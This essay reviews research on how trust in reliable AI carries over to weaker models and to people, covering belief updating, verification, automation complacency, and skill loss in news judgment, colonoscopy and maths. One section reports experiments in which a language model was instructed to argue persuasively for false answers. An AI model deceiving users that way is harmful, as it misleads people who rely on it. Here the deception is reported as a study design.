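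The effect could be weaker or stronger between an AI and a human liar than in those experiments. It should be weaker because a chatbot conversation and a call from a stranger differ in almost every way, whereas two feeds of headlines look so alike that participants have little reason to judge the second afresh. But it could be stronger because an AI user may read thousands of answers over several years, whereas participants in the experiments whose numbers appear above saw a few dozen headlines at most. Psychologists don't know how expectations formed over minutes compare with those formed over years, so the experimental results can't simply be scaled up to estimate the effect of long-term AI use.

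People also start with different assumptions about news and about one another. According to *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, a meta-analysis, truth-default theory may not apply to news. Readers may expect less truth from headlines than from conversation. *Determinants of individuals' belief in fake news*, a review, found no study in which most people trusted most fake messages. It cites two experiments by Luo and colleagues in which participants saw equal numbers of real and fake headlines and marked only 44.6% and 40% of them as real. In Bond and DePaulo's data on lies, by contrast, judges given equal numbers of truths and lies would call about 57% of the statements truthful. A shift toward expecting truth might therefore correct people's excessive doubt about headlines but worsen their tendency to believe one another too often.

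The reviewers note that the experiments themselves may explain some of the doubt, because people asked to rate headlines for accuracy know that some are probably fake. The experiments also prompt every judgment, so they can measure a change in the threshold for believing a claim but would miss a person who no longer evaluates claims unless asked.

The headline experiments also test people's ability to judge plausibility much more than their ability to judge motives, and experience with an accurate AI could weaken one ability without weakening the other. The experiments are therefore reasonable evidence about how alert people would be to false news, weaker evidence about their alertness to errors by other AI systems, and poor evidence about their alertness to human deception.

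One finding suggests that a person's general view of people affects how well they detect fraud. The review of phishing research cites Wright and Marett, who found that suspicion of humanity in general helped people detect deceptive messages more than their beliefs about risk did. This seems to conflict with Yamagishi's finding that the most trusting people were the best at working out whom to trust, and both results are correlations. But if Wright and Marett are right, an AI that changed how its users saw other people could change how often strangers deceive them.

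### What AI does to trust in people

Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, studied whether an AI's involvement changes trust in a human expert. In a simulation, 157 participants asked an academic adviser for a course schedule. The adviser worked alone, asked an AI to check the plan, or worked under an AI that monitored the conversation and intervened on its own. In half of the conditions the adviser at first missed an invalid course, but the final schedule was correct in every condition.

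Participants who saw the adviser make an error rated him as less trustworthy and were less willing to use him again, even though the error had done no harm. The AI's involvement did not significantly change either effect. Participants also did not trust the AI more after it caught the mistake, although Kim and colleagues had expected some credit to pass from the adviser to the AI.

This appears to support the view that people track each source's reliability separately, since participants blamed the error on the person who made it. If people could use a reliable AI as a benchmark for judging others, a visible correction should lower their opinion of the adviser, and it did. But participants lost about as much trust in an adviser who erred with no AI present, so the loss came from seeing the error, regardless of who pointed it out.

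The null results deserve less weight, partly because each of the six conditions had only about 26 people. By a rough calculation, a comparison between two of the three arrangements would reliably detect only differences of half a standard deviation or more. Trust fell most after an error when the adviser worked alone and least when the AI monitored automatically, which could be chance or a real effect that the experiment was too small to confirm. More importantly, participants had one brief session, did not use the AI themselves, and never had to find an error, because the simulation showed it to them. The experiment therefore measured how people assign blame for a mistake they have seen, while vigilance is mostly about noticing mistakes.

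Conversely, distrust of people might increase reliance on AI. In *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*, Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025) gave 55 Colombian students 30 situations, such as wanting to know when someone invented the light bulb or wanting revenge. For each situation, the students chose an AI chatbot, a voice assistant, a peer, an adult or a priest as a guide. They chose an adult 35% of the time and the chatbot 28%. Students who had earlier reported less trust in priests, peers and adults were more likely to choose the chatbot. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas call this "deferred trust", meaning that distrust of people redirects reliance toward AI.

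The format of the task may account for much of this. Three of the five options were human, so a student who distrusted people had only two other options. The students were also all at one university, and the study observed them only once. Still, if wary people take up AI more readily, heavy users will look more suspicious of others in a survey than light users do, even if AI has made each of them slightly less suspicious. A survey could therefore find no difference in vigilance between users and non-users even though AI had reduced it among users.

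In *A race to belief* (2025), the same two researchers found that people distinguished more between sources. They asked 102 students to place a slider between an AI and a human guide, and the students leaned toward the AI on factual questions and toward the person on social ones. The researchers then fitted a model of how evidence accumulates toward a choice. The estimated starting point was 0.52, where 0.5 means no initial lean toward either guide, and the preferences appeared in the speed and direction of accumulation. The researchers interpreted this as students responding to the kind of question, with no general bias toward AI. The model could only partly test that interpretation, because it let the speed of accumulation vary between situations but not the starting point. Still, the students' choices are hard to reconcile with people applying a single level of trust to every source.

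The clearest evidence that contact with AI changes how people later deal with one another concerns language and teamwork rather than truth. In *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova, 2024), people answered customer complaints with help from ChatGPT, which had hidden instructions to be either empathic or formal. Each participant then discussed the work face to face with another person. These conversations contained traces of the AI's wording beyond the vocabulary the task itself would have produced. In a second experiment, teams of three or four solved a problem with a voice assistant, which also influenced what they paid attention to, how they understood the task and how closely they bonded.

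Because Riedl and colleagues assigned the AI's style at random, the first experiment shows cause and effect, which the surveys of students can't. It shows that AI's effects on people can extend beyond their conversations with it. But people ordinarily pick up phrases from those they talk to, even from speakers they don't believe. The experiments didn't measure whether participants became more willing to accept what their partners told them.

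Riedl and colleagues detected the effects even when participants reported little trust in the AI, and even when the AI had limited ability. This bears on how carry-over might work, if it happens, because the erosion view usually assumes that people first come to trust the AI and then extend that trust to other sources. An influence that doesn't depend on trust would be harder to prevent, since advising users to be more sceptical of the AI wouldn't reduce it.

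## Whether people notice that another model is less reliable

Trust in a reliable AI carries over most easily when the next source is another AI. A physicist who switches from GPT-6 Astra to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash may see nothing on the screen that shows how much less reliable the new model is. How long she trusts it too much depends on how reliable she expects it to be at the start and how quickly she revises that expectation when it makes mistakes. Researchers have measured both, but only within single sessions.

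### One assistant, three tasks

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, gave 240 American adults an AI assistant for three unrelated tasks: spotting grammatical errors, planning a one-day trip and answering questions about pictures. The assistant was simulated, with scripted answers that were right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. Everyone did ten items of each task, with the tasks in one of six orders. On each item they chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, then saw the correct answer and estimated the AI's chance of getting the next one right.

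People partly carried their beliefs about the assistant's accuracy from one task to the next. A belief 10 points higher at the end of one task was associated with a belief 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next, before they had seen the assistant attempt it. People who thought the assistant was more accurate also let it answer more often.

But much of this link may come from differences between people rather than from what they had just seen. Someone who is optimistic about machines will give high numbers both at the end of one task and at the start of the next. People who were more willing to trust automation in general did start with higher beliefs, by about 8 points for each step on a five-point scale. When Biswas and colleagues compared each participant only with themselves, the link shrank to 0.4 points per 10, too little to distinguish from zero.

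That last estimate is probably too low. Each person changed tasks only twice, so it depends on whether people whose belief was higher at the end of the second task than at the end of the first also had a higher belief at the start of the third than at the start of the second. Someone whose belief happened to be unusually high at the start of the second task will tend to finish that task with a high belief too, but start the third closer to their usual level, which hides some real carry-over.

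The assistant's actual accuracy is a better guide to cause and effect, because the order of the tasks was random. Each 10-point increase in its accuracy on one task raised people's opening beliefs about the next one by 0.9 points. An increase from 30% to 90% would therefore raise those beliefs by only about 5 points. So beliefs do carry over between tasks, but only slightly after ten items.

Biswas and colleagues treat it as rational for people to reset their trust completely between tasks, which seems too strict. Someone who has watched an assistant fail at grammar has learned a little about the whole system. Applying that impression to another task is a mistake only when people do so more than the true correlation between the assistant's performance on the two tasks justifies, and an experiment with scripted accuracy can't measure that correlation for real models. The participants also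 used the same assistant throughout. They might have carried less of their impression over to a system they knew was different, or just as much if they thought of "AI" as one thing.

### How many checked answers it takes

Within each task, people's beliefs moved in the right direction, but the steps were about half as large as they should have been under Bayes' rule. To calculate the correct size, Biswas and colleagues asked everyone in advance what they would believe if the AI's next answer were right, and what they would believe if it were wrong. From the replies, they worked out how firmly each person held the opening belief, expressed as a number of past observations, and then applied Bayes' rule.

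Suppose that a user expects a new model to be right 90% of the time, and holds this belief as firmly as if she had already seen ten answers, nine of them right. In fact the model is right 60% of the time. After she has checked *n* of its answers and found six in ten correct, her estimate should be

(9 + 0.6n) / (10 + n)

This falls below 70% after about 20 checked answers, or about 40 if she counts each answer as half an observation. But the experiment measured how far people's beliefs moved at each step, not how much weight they gave the evidence. If each answer moves her half as far as it should from her current belief, she needs about 80 answers, because the steps get smaller before she has caught up.

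How firmly she holds her initial belief matters even more. With these percentages, if that belief carries as much weight as a given number of checked answers, she always needs twice that number.

| What her 90% belief is worth | Checked answers until it falls below 70% | If each counts half | Answers used by then, if each counts half and she checks one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 observations | 20 | 40 | 400 |
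| 100 observations | 200 | 400 | 4,000 |
| 1,000 observations | 2,000 | 4,000 | 40,000 |

A heavy user who thinks the new model is much like the AI she already uses could be in the bottom row. If she thinks of it as unfamiliar but has vaguely high hopes for it, she is in the top row. How she classifies the model therefore matters more than how well she reasons about its errors.

The table's estimates are too pessimistic for a user who suspects that the new model may be of a different kind. Suppose she thinks there is a 5% chance that it is right only 60% of the time, and otherwise assumes 98%. If two of its first five answers turn out wrong, which is the average for the weaker kind of model, she should be about 83% sure that it is that kind. Someone who allows for this possibility can learn from five checks what would otherwise take hundreds, but only if she checks the answers.

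### Advisers who are always wrong

Four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) show how much noticing an unreliable model depends on learning the right answers. Participants answered 30 tricky two-option questions, mostly about physics and probability, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. In most of the experiments, the adviser was a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. Over the first four questions, it established a track record by arguing for the right answer always, half the time or never. On the fifth, it always argued against the participant's initial answer.

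The third experiment, with 420 students, is the most informative. It randomly assigned some students to see the correct answer after each question. On the fifth question, the adviser had to talk each student out of the correct answer they had given with the most confidence. Some students talked with the adviser, while others saw only a one-line hint naming its answer.

| Share who adopted the false answer on the last question | Adviser right on the first four | Adviser wrong on the first four |
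|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

With feedback, students followed the adviser with the good record far more often. Without feedback, the rates were 38% and 48%, a gap small enough to be chance. An earlier experiment without feedback used the questions participants felt least sure about. The adviser persuaded them 90% of the time after four right answers and 89% of the time after four wrong ones.

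Feedback taught students to discount a bad adviser, but it also made them more likely to accept a good adviser's errors. Two-thirds of those who had seen the good adviser proved right four times gave up their own correct answer for its wrong one. Users of a highly reliable AI are usually in the same position, because they have plenty of evidence that the AI is good, which makes its rare errors more persuasive.

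Students noticed some individual falsehoods. Over the first four questions of the third experiment, when students who got no feedback disagreed with an adviser in conversation, it persuaded them 81% of the time when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. Yet the students who had just resisted some of its false arguments trusted it no less on the last question. In the second experiment, participants rated the bad adviser as wrong more often than the good one, but followed it just as readily. These results cast doubt on the idea that people keep track of how reliable each source is, because conflicts with what they already know are the main evidence most people have about a source's reliability.

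People's knowledge did protect them on the question at hand, but people usually consult an AI about things they don't know. Across all four experiments, a model's advantage in arguing for the truth was about 17 percentage points when participants were 90% confident of their own answer, and about one point when they were 50% confident.

In the fourth experiment, GPT-5 advised some participants, another participant advised each of the others, and everyone got feedback. People ended up agreeing with the AI in 83% of conversations and with the human in 65%. A good record also helped the AI more. On the last question, the AI persuaded 90% of people after four right answers and 55% after a mixed record. Human advisers persuaded 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance.

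Participants weren't told whether their adviser was a human or an AI, and 53% of those with a human adviser thought it was an AI, so we can't safely conclude that people give machines extra credit for being machines. The advisers also argued differently. The AI's messages were about four times as long and full of calculations, while human advisers often defended correct answers with false reasons, such as "Mount Everest isn't even a mile tall". Participants may have given a good record more weight when the arguments also sounded competent, as a language model's arguments nearly always will, whether the model is weak or strong.

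Reliance on the AI was high from the first conversation, when it won 83% of disagreements. Jones and colleagues conclude that people mostly start with trust and lose it when they see errors, although one exploratory comparison suggests that a perfect record still increased trust somewhat. People may start with high trust because they believe anything that argues fluently, in which case years with a good AI would add little to their trust in a bad one. Their initial trust may instead come from good experiences with AI outside the laboratory. These explanations have opposite implications for whether reliable AI is to blame, but an experiment can't distinguish between them unless it varies people's previous use of AI.

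A model instructed to argue for a falsehood also differs from a weak model that makes mistakes, because the weak model might hedge or contradict itself more. Participants who had used the always-wrong adviser and received feedback could not tell which kind it was. They thought it about equally likely that it was making errors and that somebody had told it to mislead them.

### What feedback cannot fix

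People can still trust an AI too much or too little when they promptly learn whether its advice was right. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), medical doctors diagnosed 30 patients from lists of symptoms, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 71% of the time. The doctors made their own diagnosis, saw the AI's, gave a final answer, learned the correct one and then rated their trust in the AI. They accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

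The AI's accuracy never changed, so some of these swings were probably reactions to chance runs of good or bad advice. Others may reflect lasting differences between doctors, because the study didn't assign trust at random and had only 20 doctors in each condition. In later experiments, Srinivasan and Thomason had the AI present reasons against its advice when a user's trust was high and reasons for it when trust was low. This cut mistaken reliance, both too much and too little, by up to 38%.

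Feedback also shows how reliable a source is on average, while the user has to judge each answer separately. In Shaw and Nave's experiments on cognitive surrender, the same person received both right and wrong answers from the same chatbot. Even someone who knew that it sometimes failed had to work through the puzzle to tell whether a particular answer was wrong. This may partly explain why payment and feedback reduced the problem without eliminating it. In their second experiment, which added time pressure, correct chatbot answers offset some of the accuracy people lost by hurrying, while wrong answers lowered accuracy with or without time pressure.

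Shaw and Nave distinguish surrender from cognitive offloading, in which a person delegates a defined task, as with a calculator, but stays in charge of the reasoning. Participants who trusted AI more surrendered more. We would expect this if a long run of good answers led people to surrender, but participants had formed their trust before the study, and it may have had nothing to do with good answers.

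### The verification trap

In ordinary life nobody gives users the right answers, so a user gets most of her feedback on an AI's reliability by checking its answers herself. If she stops checking because the AI seems reliable, she also stops learning whether it is. This verification trap does the most harm when the AI changes.

Suppose a wrong answer costs a user $20, and a check takes 50 cents' worth of her time and always finds the error. If the model is wrong 2% of the time, a check saves 40 cents on average, so it isn't worth making. If she switches to a model that is wrong 46% of the time, a check saves $9.20 on average, and she should check every answer. But she still believes the error rate is 2%, so she doesn't check, and therefore doesn't discover that the rate is higher.

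She can solve this cheaply by checking one answer in twenty, at a cost of two and a half cents per answer. On average, she would find her first error after about 43 answers from the weaker model and about 1,000 from the stronger one. Spot checks would let her discover a bad model, even though they seem wasteful with a good one. It would make sense to concentrate them on the first answers from any new model, when an unexpected result would be most useful.

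In some subjects, people can see for themselves that an answer was wrong. Biswas and colleagues give the example of a program that won't run, in defence of showing participants the right answers. Jones and colleagues list cases where mistakes are harder to detect. Bad advice on diet or careers may take years to show, and by then many other things will have affected the outcome. Some questions about history or a quarrel with a friend never get a definite answer. A programmer should therefore notice a weaker model fairly soon, while someone who uses it for advice about her marriage may never notice.

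The problem can get worse when people watch one another. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Ahana Biswas, 2026, not the Biswas of the three-task experiment) simulated 400 users who could solve a problem alone, accept an AI's answer or verify it. Users who verified an answer learned whether it was correct, while those who accepted it unchecked got a weaker and more favorable signal. In one version, seeing others accept answers unchecked made each user more inclined to do the same, and a measure of harm from unchecked errors rose from about 0.30 to 0.51, on a scale where 1 would mean accepting a wrong answer every time. Letting users see when others had verified an answer reversed this trend.

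The model's rules already contain the trap, so its results cannot show that people fall into it. They do suggest that it matters whether people in an office can see their colleagues checking. At present, everyone can see when a colleague pastes in an AI's answer, but usually not when a colleague spends ten minutes confirming it.

In an automation experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), participants steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automatic system watched the engines. They missed far more of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. They did well when watching the system was their only job. Psychologists call it automation complacency when people monitor a system less because it has worked well. Bailey and Scerbo later found that people monitored highly reliable systems less well as reliability rose.

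Here the failures were visible, but participants missed them because their attention was elsewhere. Complacency and the verification trap are therefore separate problems, though one person can have both. A busy user may overlook an obvious error, and a careful reader may miss an error that can only be found by checking another source. The effect of variable reliability is mildly encouraging, because the uneven performance of today's models may keep some users alert.

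### An answer always on offer

People check an answer only if they doubt it, and having a ready answer seems to remove that doubt. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and let them decline to answer any question. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, so that the AI, Step 3.5 Flash, was almost always wrong.

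In one of the five experiments, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the time, compared with 3% for people who could ask the AI. In a later experiment, when no money was at stake, people who had the AI answered 10% of questions correctly, and their average confidence was 76 out of 100. People who had to rely on memory answered 28% correctly, and their average confidence was 30.

Financial stakes made participants slightly more cautious. In the third round, they gained ten cents for a right answer and lost ten for a wrong one, with a reminder before each question. Those with access to the AI then consulted it on an average of 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and declined to answer 8% of the time instead of 2%. People without AI declined 41% of the time under the same stakes. The rates were similar when the advice appeared without participants asking for it, as summaries now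 do above search results. In that case, they declined 1% of the time without stakes and 7% with them.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation can't explain this, because the advice was nearly always wrong. But that argument holds only for participants who knew the advice was wrong. A participant who had found AI good at film trivia could reasonably have expected the same here. When the researchers tested some stronger models, including GPT-5.5, the models failed on the hardest question but were often right on the others. So participants may have made the error at issue, by applying an expectation that suited the AI they knew to one that was much worse.

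This reading is a guess, and testing it would require comparing people with different histories of AI use. People may instead find it uncomfortable to say "I don't know" with an answer in front of them, wherever it comes from. Offering the same wrong answers from an anonymous stranger would be a useful control. In either case, people in the experiments lost a habit that would have protected them from a weak model, at least while the model was there. The experiments didn't test whether they would also answer too readily the next day, without AI.

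### Updates behind the same name

Companies change the models behind familiar names, and users then have to judge whether a system they already trust has got better or worse. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) studied a simple version of this problem in *Assessing Policy Updates*. Participants watched a software agent collect coloured balls and avoid lava on a grid, corrected its moves, and then decided whether the updated agent was an improvement. The researchers had warned them that updates could make it worse.

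Participants still tended to assume that an update had helped. They judged best when they saw the old and new agents side by side on a board where the agents' scores differed most, and this comparison was especially helpful when the update had made the agent worse. Demonstrations on the board they had just corrected, or on a random one, helped less. Participants had supplied the corrections themselves, which gave them a reason to hope the update had worked, so the bias may be weaker when a company makes the change. But Solomon and colleagues cite earlier work by Zhang and others in which users often kept trusting a system after an update had lowered its performance.

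Modest declines in reliability are hard to notice, even for a user who checks every answer. Suppose an update lowers a model's accuracy from 98% to 94%, tripling its errors. In fifty answers, she should expect to find three errors instead of one. But about one time in five, she will find no more than one by chance, and so see no sign of a change. Comparing the old and new versions on the same questions would reveal the difference much faster, especially on questions chosen because the versions disagree. Few users can arrange that comparison, but a company could.

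### Whether distrust spreads further than trust

The effects of a bad experience with one algorithm can also spread to others, which counts against the fear that people will trust every model alike. In *One Bad Apple*, Richardson, Sachin and Schecter (2024) report a survey experiment in which people dealt with several algorithms on different tasks. According to Biswas and colleagues' summary, people who saw one algorithm perform badly became less willing to use unrelated ones. Richardson and colleagues attribute this to a loss of faith in what humans and AI can achieve together.

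Biswas and colleagues also describe an experiment by Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025) in which participants who saw one AI behave harmfully became more distrustful of AI systems in general. Participants generalised less to other humans when a human behaved harmfully.

If one system's failure lowers people's trust in every system, a person who has had trouble with a weak chatbot will be careful with the next. She may also refuse good advice from a strong one, as the doctors did when their trust was low. But neither experiment started with a long period of excellent service, so they don't show whether trust built up over such a period would survive a failure.

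A stronger reaction to failure also doesn't prove that distrust spreads more easily than trust. The user whose 90% belief is worth ten observations should raise it to 90.9% after one more right answer, but lower it to 81.8% after a wrong one. The error moves her about nine times as far even if she is unbiased, because errors are rarer and so carry more information. If the model really is right nine times in ten, nine small steps up will roughly cancel one large step down. A fair test would give one group an AI that beat their expectations and another group an AI that fell short by the same margin, then ask both groups how much they trust a third system. The three-task experiment comes closest, but its analysis fitted a single slope to good and bad experience, so it could not detect a difference between their effects.

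Outside the laboratory, a more important difference is that people must notice an error before they distrust a model because of it. In four experiments, Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman found that people relied less on algorithms after "blatant" mistakes, which even someone with little expertise can confidently recognise. A strong model that miscounts the letters in a word may therefore lose more trust than a weak one that gets the dose of an unfamiliar drug slightly wrong. People can keep trusting a fluent model for a long time on subjects they don't know, because nothing appears to have gone wrong. So even if a bad experience spreads further than a good one, people may have too few bad experiences for distrust to protect them.

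The experiment by Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis is also relevant to human deceivers. If people hold one AI's conduct against all AI systems, but are slower to hold one person's conduct against everyone, they seem to treat AI systems as a single kind and people as individuals. If judgments about accuracy work the same way as judgments about harm, which they may not, people's trust in a reliable AI should carry over to a less reliable AI much more easily than to a salesman.

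## Whether the skill of spotting falsehoods fades without practice

A user who trusts each source the right amount can still become easier to fool if she gets worse at telling true claims from false ones. Most experiments on trust in AI last less than an hour, too short to show a skill fading. One study followed people for a month as they judged news items with a chatbot's help and then without it.

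### A month of checking news with a chatbot

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) began with 105 adults in the United States and Britain, of whom 67 remained after 28 dropped out and 10 failed attention checks. They took part in sessions at weeks 0, 2 and 4. In each session they judged whether four news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fabricated. They then discussed the same items with a chatbot built on GPT-4o, for up to nine exchanges per item, and judged them again. Finally, they judged new items on their own.

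The researchers made the chatbot as reliable as they could. It searched the web for the headline, checked the picture for signs that AI had made it, and tried to persuade people of the right answer. Before the study, the researchers tested the chatbot on 55 items and removed the six it got wrong.

People were on average 21 points more accurate about items after discussing them with the chatbot. But their accuracy on new items, judged without the chatbot, was 15.3 points lower at week 4 than at week 0. Almost all of that decline was on fabricated items, where accuracy fell by about 13 points every two weeks. On real items it fell by 1.5 points every two weeks, too little to distinguish from no change.

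Both scores behind the 15-point fall come from the end of a session, just after people had used the chatbot, so MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* is not quite right to describe the fall as a comparison with "before the study started". Accuracy at the start of a session, before any help, is a better guide to how people would judge news on an ordinary day. It fell by 6.8 points over the month, which was not statistically significant.

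People's ordinary judgment may still have been harmed. If the scores at the start of sessions were about as precise as those at the end, the true change could have been between a 15-point fall and a 2-point rise. By the same rough calculation, the difference between the two declines could also be due to chance. So the study leaves open whether people got worse in general, only right after using the chatbot, or perhaps not at all.

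### Harder fakes or duller judges

Nobody in the study worked without AI, as Rani and colleagues acknowledge. People who judged news three times in a month with no chatbot might have declined just as much.

Ordinary tiredness can't explain a decline. The sessions took about 40 minutes, the new items came last, and people earned the same however well they did, but all of this was equally true at week 0. People may have been more bored by their third visit, but boredom doesn't fit the errors very well. People who clicked at random would have got worse on real items too, and people who clicked "real" to finish sooner would have got better on them.

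A difference in the items fits the results better. At week 4, people caught fewer fabricated items but accepted real ones as often as before, as would be expected if that week's fabricated items happened to be more convincing. The researchers selected items at random, which would even out their difficulty if any item could appear in any week. But they had only 49 items to distribute across the study's phases, and their statistical model adjusted for differences between people but not between items.

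The scores on real and fabricated items also help separate sensitivity from the threshold for calling an item false. Suppose that at week 0 people caught 75% of the fabricated items and accepted 70% of the real ones. These starting values are invented, but the changes in the second row follow the trends Rani and colleagues measured.

| | Fabricated items caught | Real items accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
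| Week 0 | 75% | 70% | 1.2 |
| Week 4, following the measured trends | 49% | 67% | 0.4 |
| Week 4, if only the threshold had moved | 49% | 89% | 1.2 |

If people had only come to expect truth, their acceptance of real items should have risen by about 19 points in this example. Allowing for sampling error, the measured trend is compatible with a rise of at most about 9 points, which suggests lower sensitivity. This conclusion depends on the starting values. If people already accepted 90% of the real items, their acceptance could have risen by only about 8 points, and the study could have missed a rise that small.

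However, d′ measures how well a person does on a particular set of items, so it falls if the person gets worse or the fakes get better. The analysis makes it less likely that people merely became more trusting, but it can't distinguish lost skill from harder fakes.

If people really did lose skill, disuse is an unlikely reason. They spent about two hours in the sessions over the whole month, and they spent much of that time judging news, which is practice. They may instead have got used to letting the chatbot do the work. The share of their messages that agreed with it rose from 20.9% to 28.5%. One participant said that the chatbot had done the cross-checking and that she or he had been "fairly passive in this process". (Rani and colleagues use this person's remarks to illustrate both people who grew more sceptical of the AI and people who grew dependent on it, so their categories are probably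 loose.)

Passivity doesn't fully explain the result either, since the researchers asked participants to judge every item. Participants would also need to have put less effort into those judgments, which is plausible, but nobody measured their effort on the final items.

### Doctors who work with and without AI

The best-known evidence of skill loss after AI use comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI to mark suspicious growths on the screen. The centres then used the AI or left it off depending on the date of the examination. When working without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before it was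 introduced, and in 22.4% in the three months after.

Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. But other things could have changed besides the doctors. Poland suspended its screening programme partway through the study, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), the clinical AI researcher Venet Osmani suggests that the heavier workload could have lowered detection. He also doubts that doctors with an average of over 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study did not report how long doctors spent examining the bowel, which could strongly affect what they found.

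Another result from the study supports these doubts. When the AI was on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, down from 28.4% before the AI was introduced. An earlier trial of the same device had found a relative improvement of about 20%, which would have raised the original rate to about 34%. Either the doctors had become much worse within weeks, or something else about the later period made adenomas rarer or harder to find. Budzyń and colleagues prefer the first explanation, and suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefits of AI because doctors in them did worse on their days without it. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex but could not adjust for how rushed the doctors were.

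Critics also object that other measures of detection did not fall significantly, which *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) calls difficult to reconcile with a real loss of skill. This objection is only partly fair, because the average number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about the same proportional drop as in the main result, though with too much variation to rule out chance. The number of advanced adenomas stayed at about 0.06 per examination, so if the doctors lost any skill, it was probably in finding smaller or less advanced growths.

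A newer Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again, and counted those in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
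|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. For the experienced doctors, the range of plausible effects excludes a fall as large as the one in the Polish study, though the two studies counted different things. The inexperienced doctors had more than a year of further training between the first and last stages, which could have hidden a loss. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) describes a three-year Japanese study of 53 doctors. Those who were already good at finding adenomas kept improving on examinations without AI, while the others did not change significantly. Ordinary learning over the three years could also have masked some harm.

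Pedersen and colleagues note that their doctors had stopped using the AI by the final stage, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. They suggest that detection might fall only while doctors are switching between working with AI and working without it, and then recover. Budzyń and colleagues cite two experiments that fit this idea. In one, doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when AI was helping them. In the other, doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support.

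A temporary effect of this kind would still matter for ordinary AI users because, like the Polish doctors, they alternate between using AI and doing without it. They ask an AI about one claim in the morning and judge another on their own in the afternoon, and few stop using it for months at a time. But the doctors' task was a visual search, and nobody has shown that using a chatbot makes people listen less carefully to a salesman later that day.

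Before-and-after comparisons are also a poor way to identify lost skill, because they can show a decline but can't separate lost skill from changes in effort or in the mix of cases, or from longer-term trends (*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, 2026).

### Exams, fractions and giving up

Experiments in schools and online avoid part of this problem by assigning AI at random. Tsipursky (2026), in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, describes one by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues with nearly 1,000 high-school mathematics students. Some practised with a chatbot that would give them answers, some with an AI tutor that guided them through each problem, and some without AI. The chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the tutor by 127%. In an exam without AI, the chatbot group scored 17% lower than the group that had practised without AI, while the tutor group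 did about as well as that group.

The chatbot users may simply have learned less from practice than their classmates, without losing any mathematics they already knew. Adults mostly learned to judge other people's claims long before they had AI, so evidence that AI prevents people from learning a skill is more relevant to children who grow up with AI.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* reports three experiments in which adults briefly worked with GPT-5 and then lost access to it without warning. They solved fraction problems in the first two and answered questions about a text in the third. The AI had the correct solutions, so a person could type "answer?" and get one. Everyone could skip problems, and there was no penalty for skipping or for a wrong answer. The table compares results on the last three problems, which everyone did alone. The final column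 is calculated from the others.

| Experiment | Group | Solved | Skipped | Solved, of those attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, 307 people | Had used AI | 57% | 20% | 71% |
| | No AI | 73% | 11% | 82% |
| Fractions, 585 people | Had used AI | 71% | 10% | 79% |
| | No AI | 77% | 7% | 83% |
| Reading, 168 people | Had used AI | 76% | 8% | 83% |
| | No AI | 89% | 1% | 90% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. The researchers excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, but weak participants with AI could avoid exclusion by copying answers. The second experiment instead used a test given before the AI appeared, and its gap was 6 points, compared with 16 in the first. The difference in skipping there was also small enough to be due to chance.

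Some of the gap comes from practice that only one group got. The people without AI had just worked through a series of similar problems and seen the correct solution after each mistake, while many of those with AI had copied answers. The AI group can't have forgotten how to multiply fractions in ten or fifteen minutes with a chatbot. Some of the gap also comes from people giving up, since the differences are smaller among the problems they attempted. The researchers suggest that instant answers make unaided work feel slower and harder by comparison.

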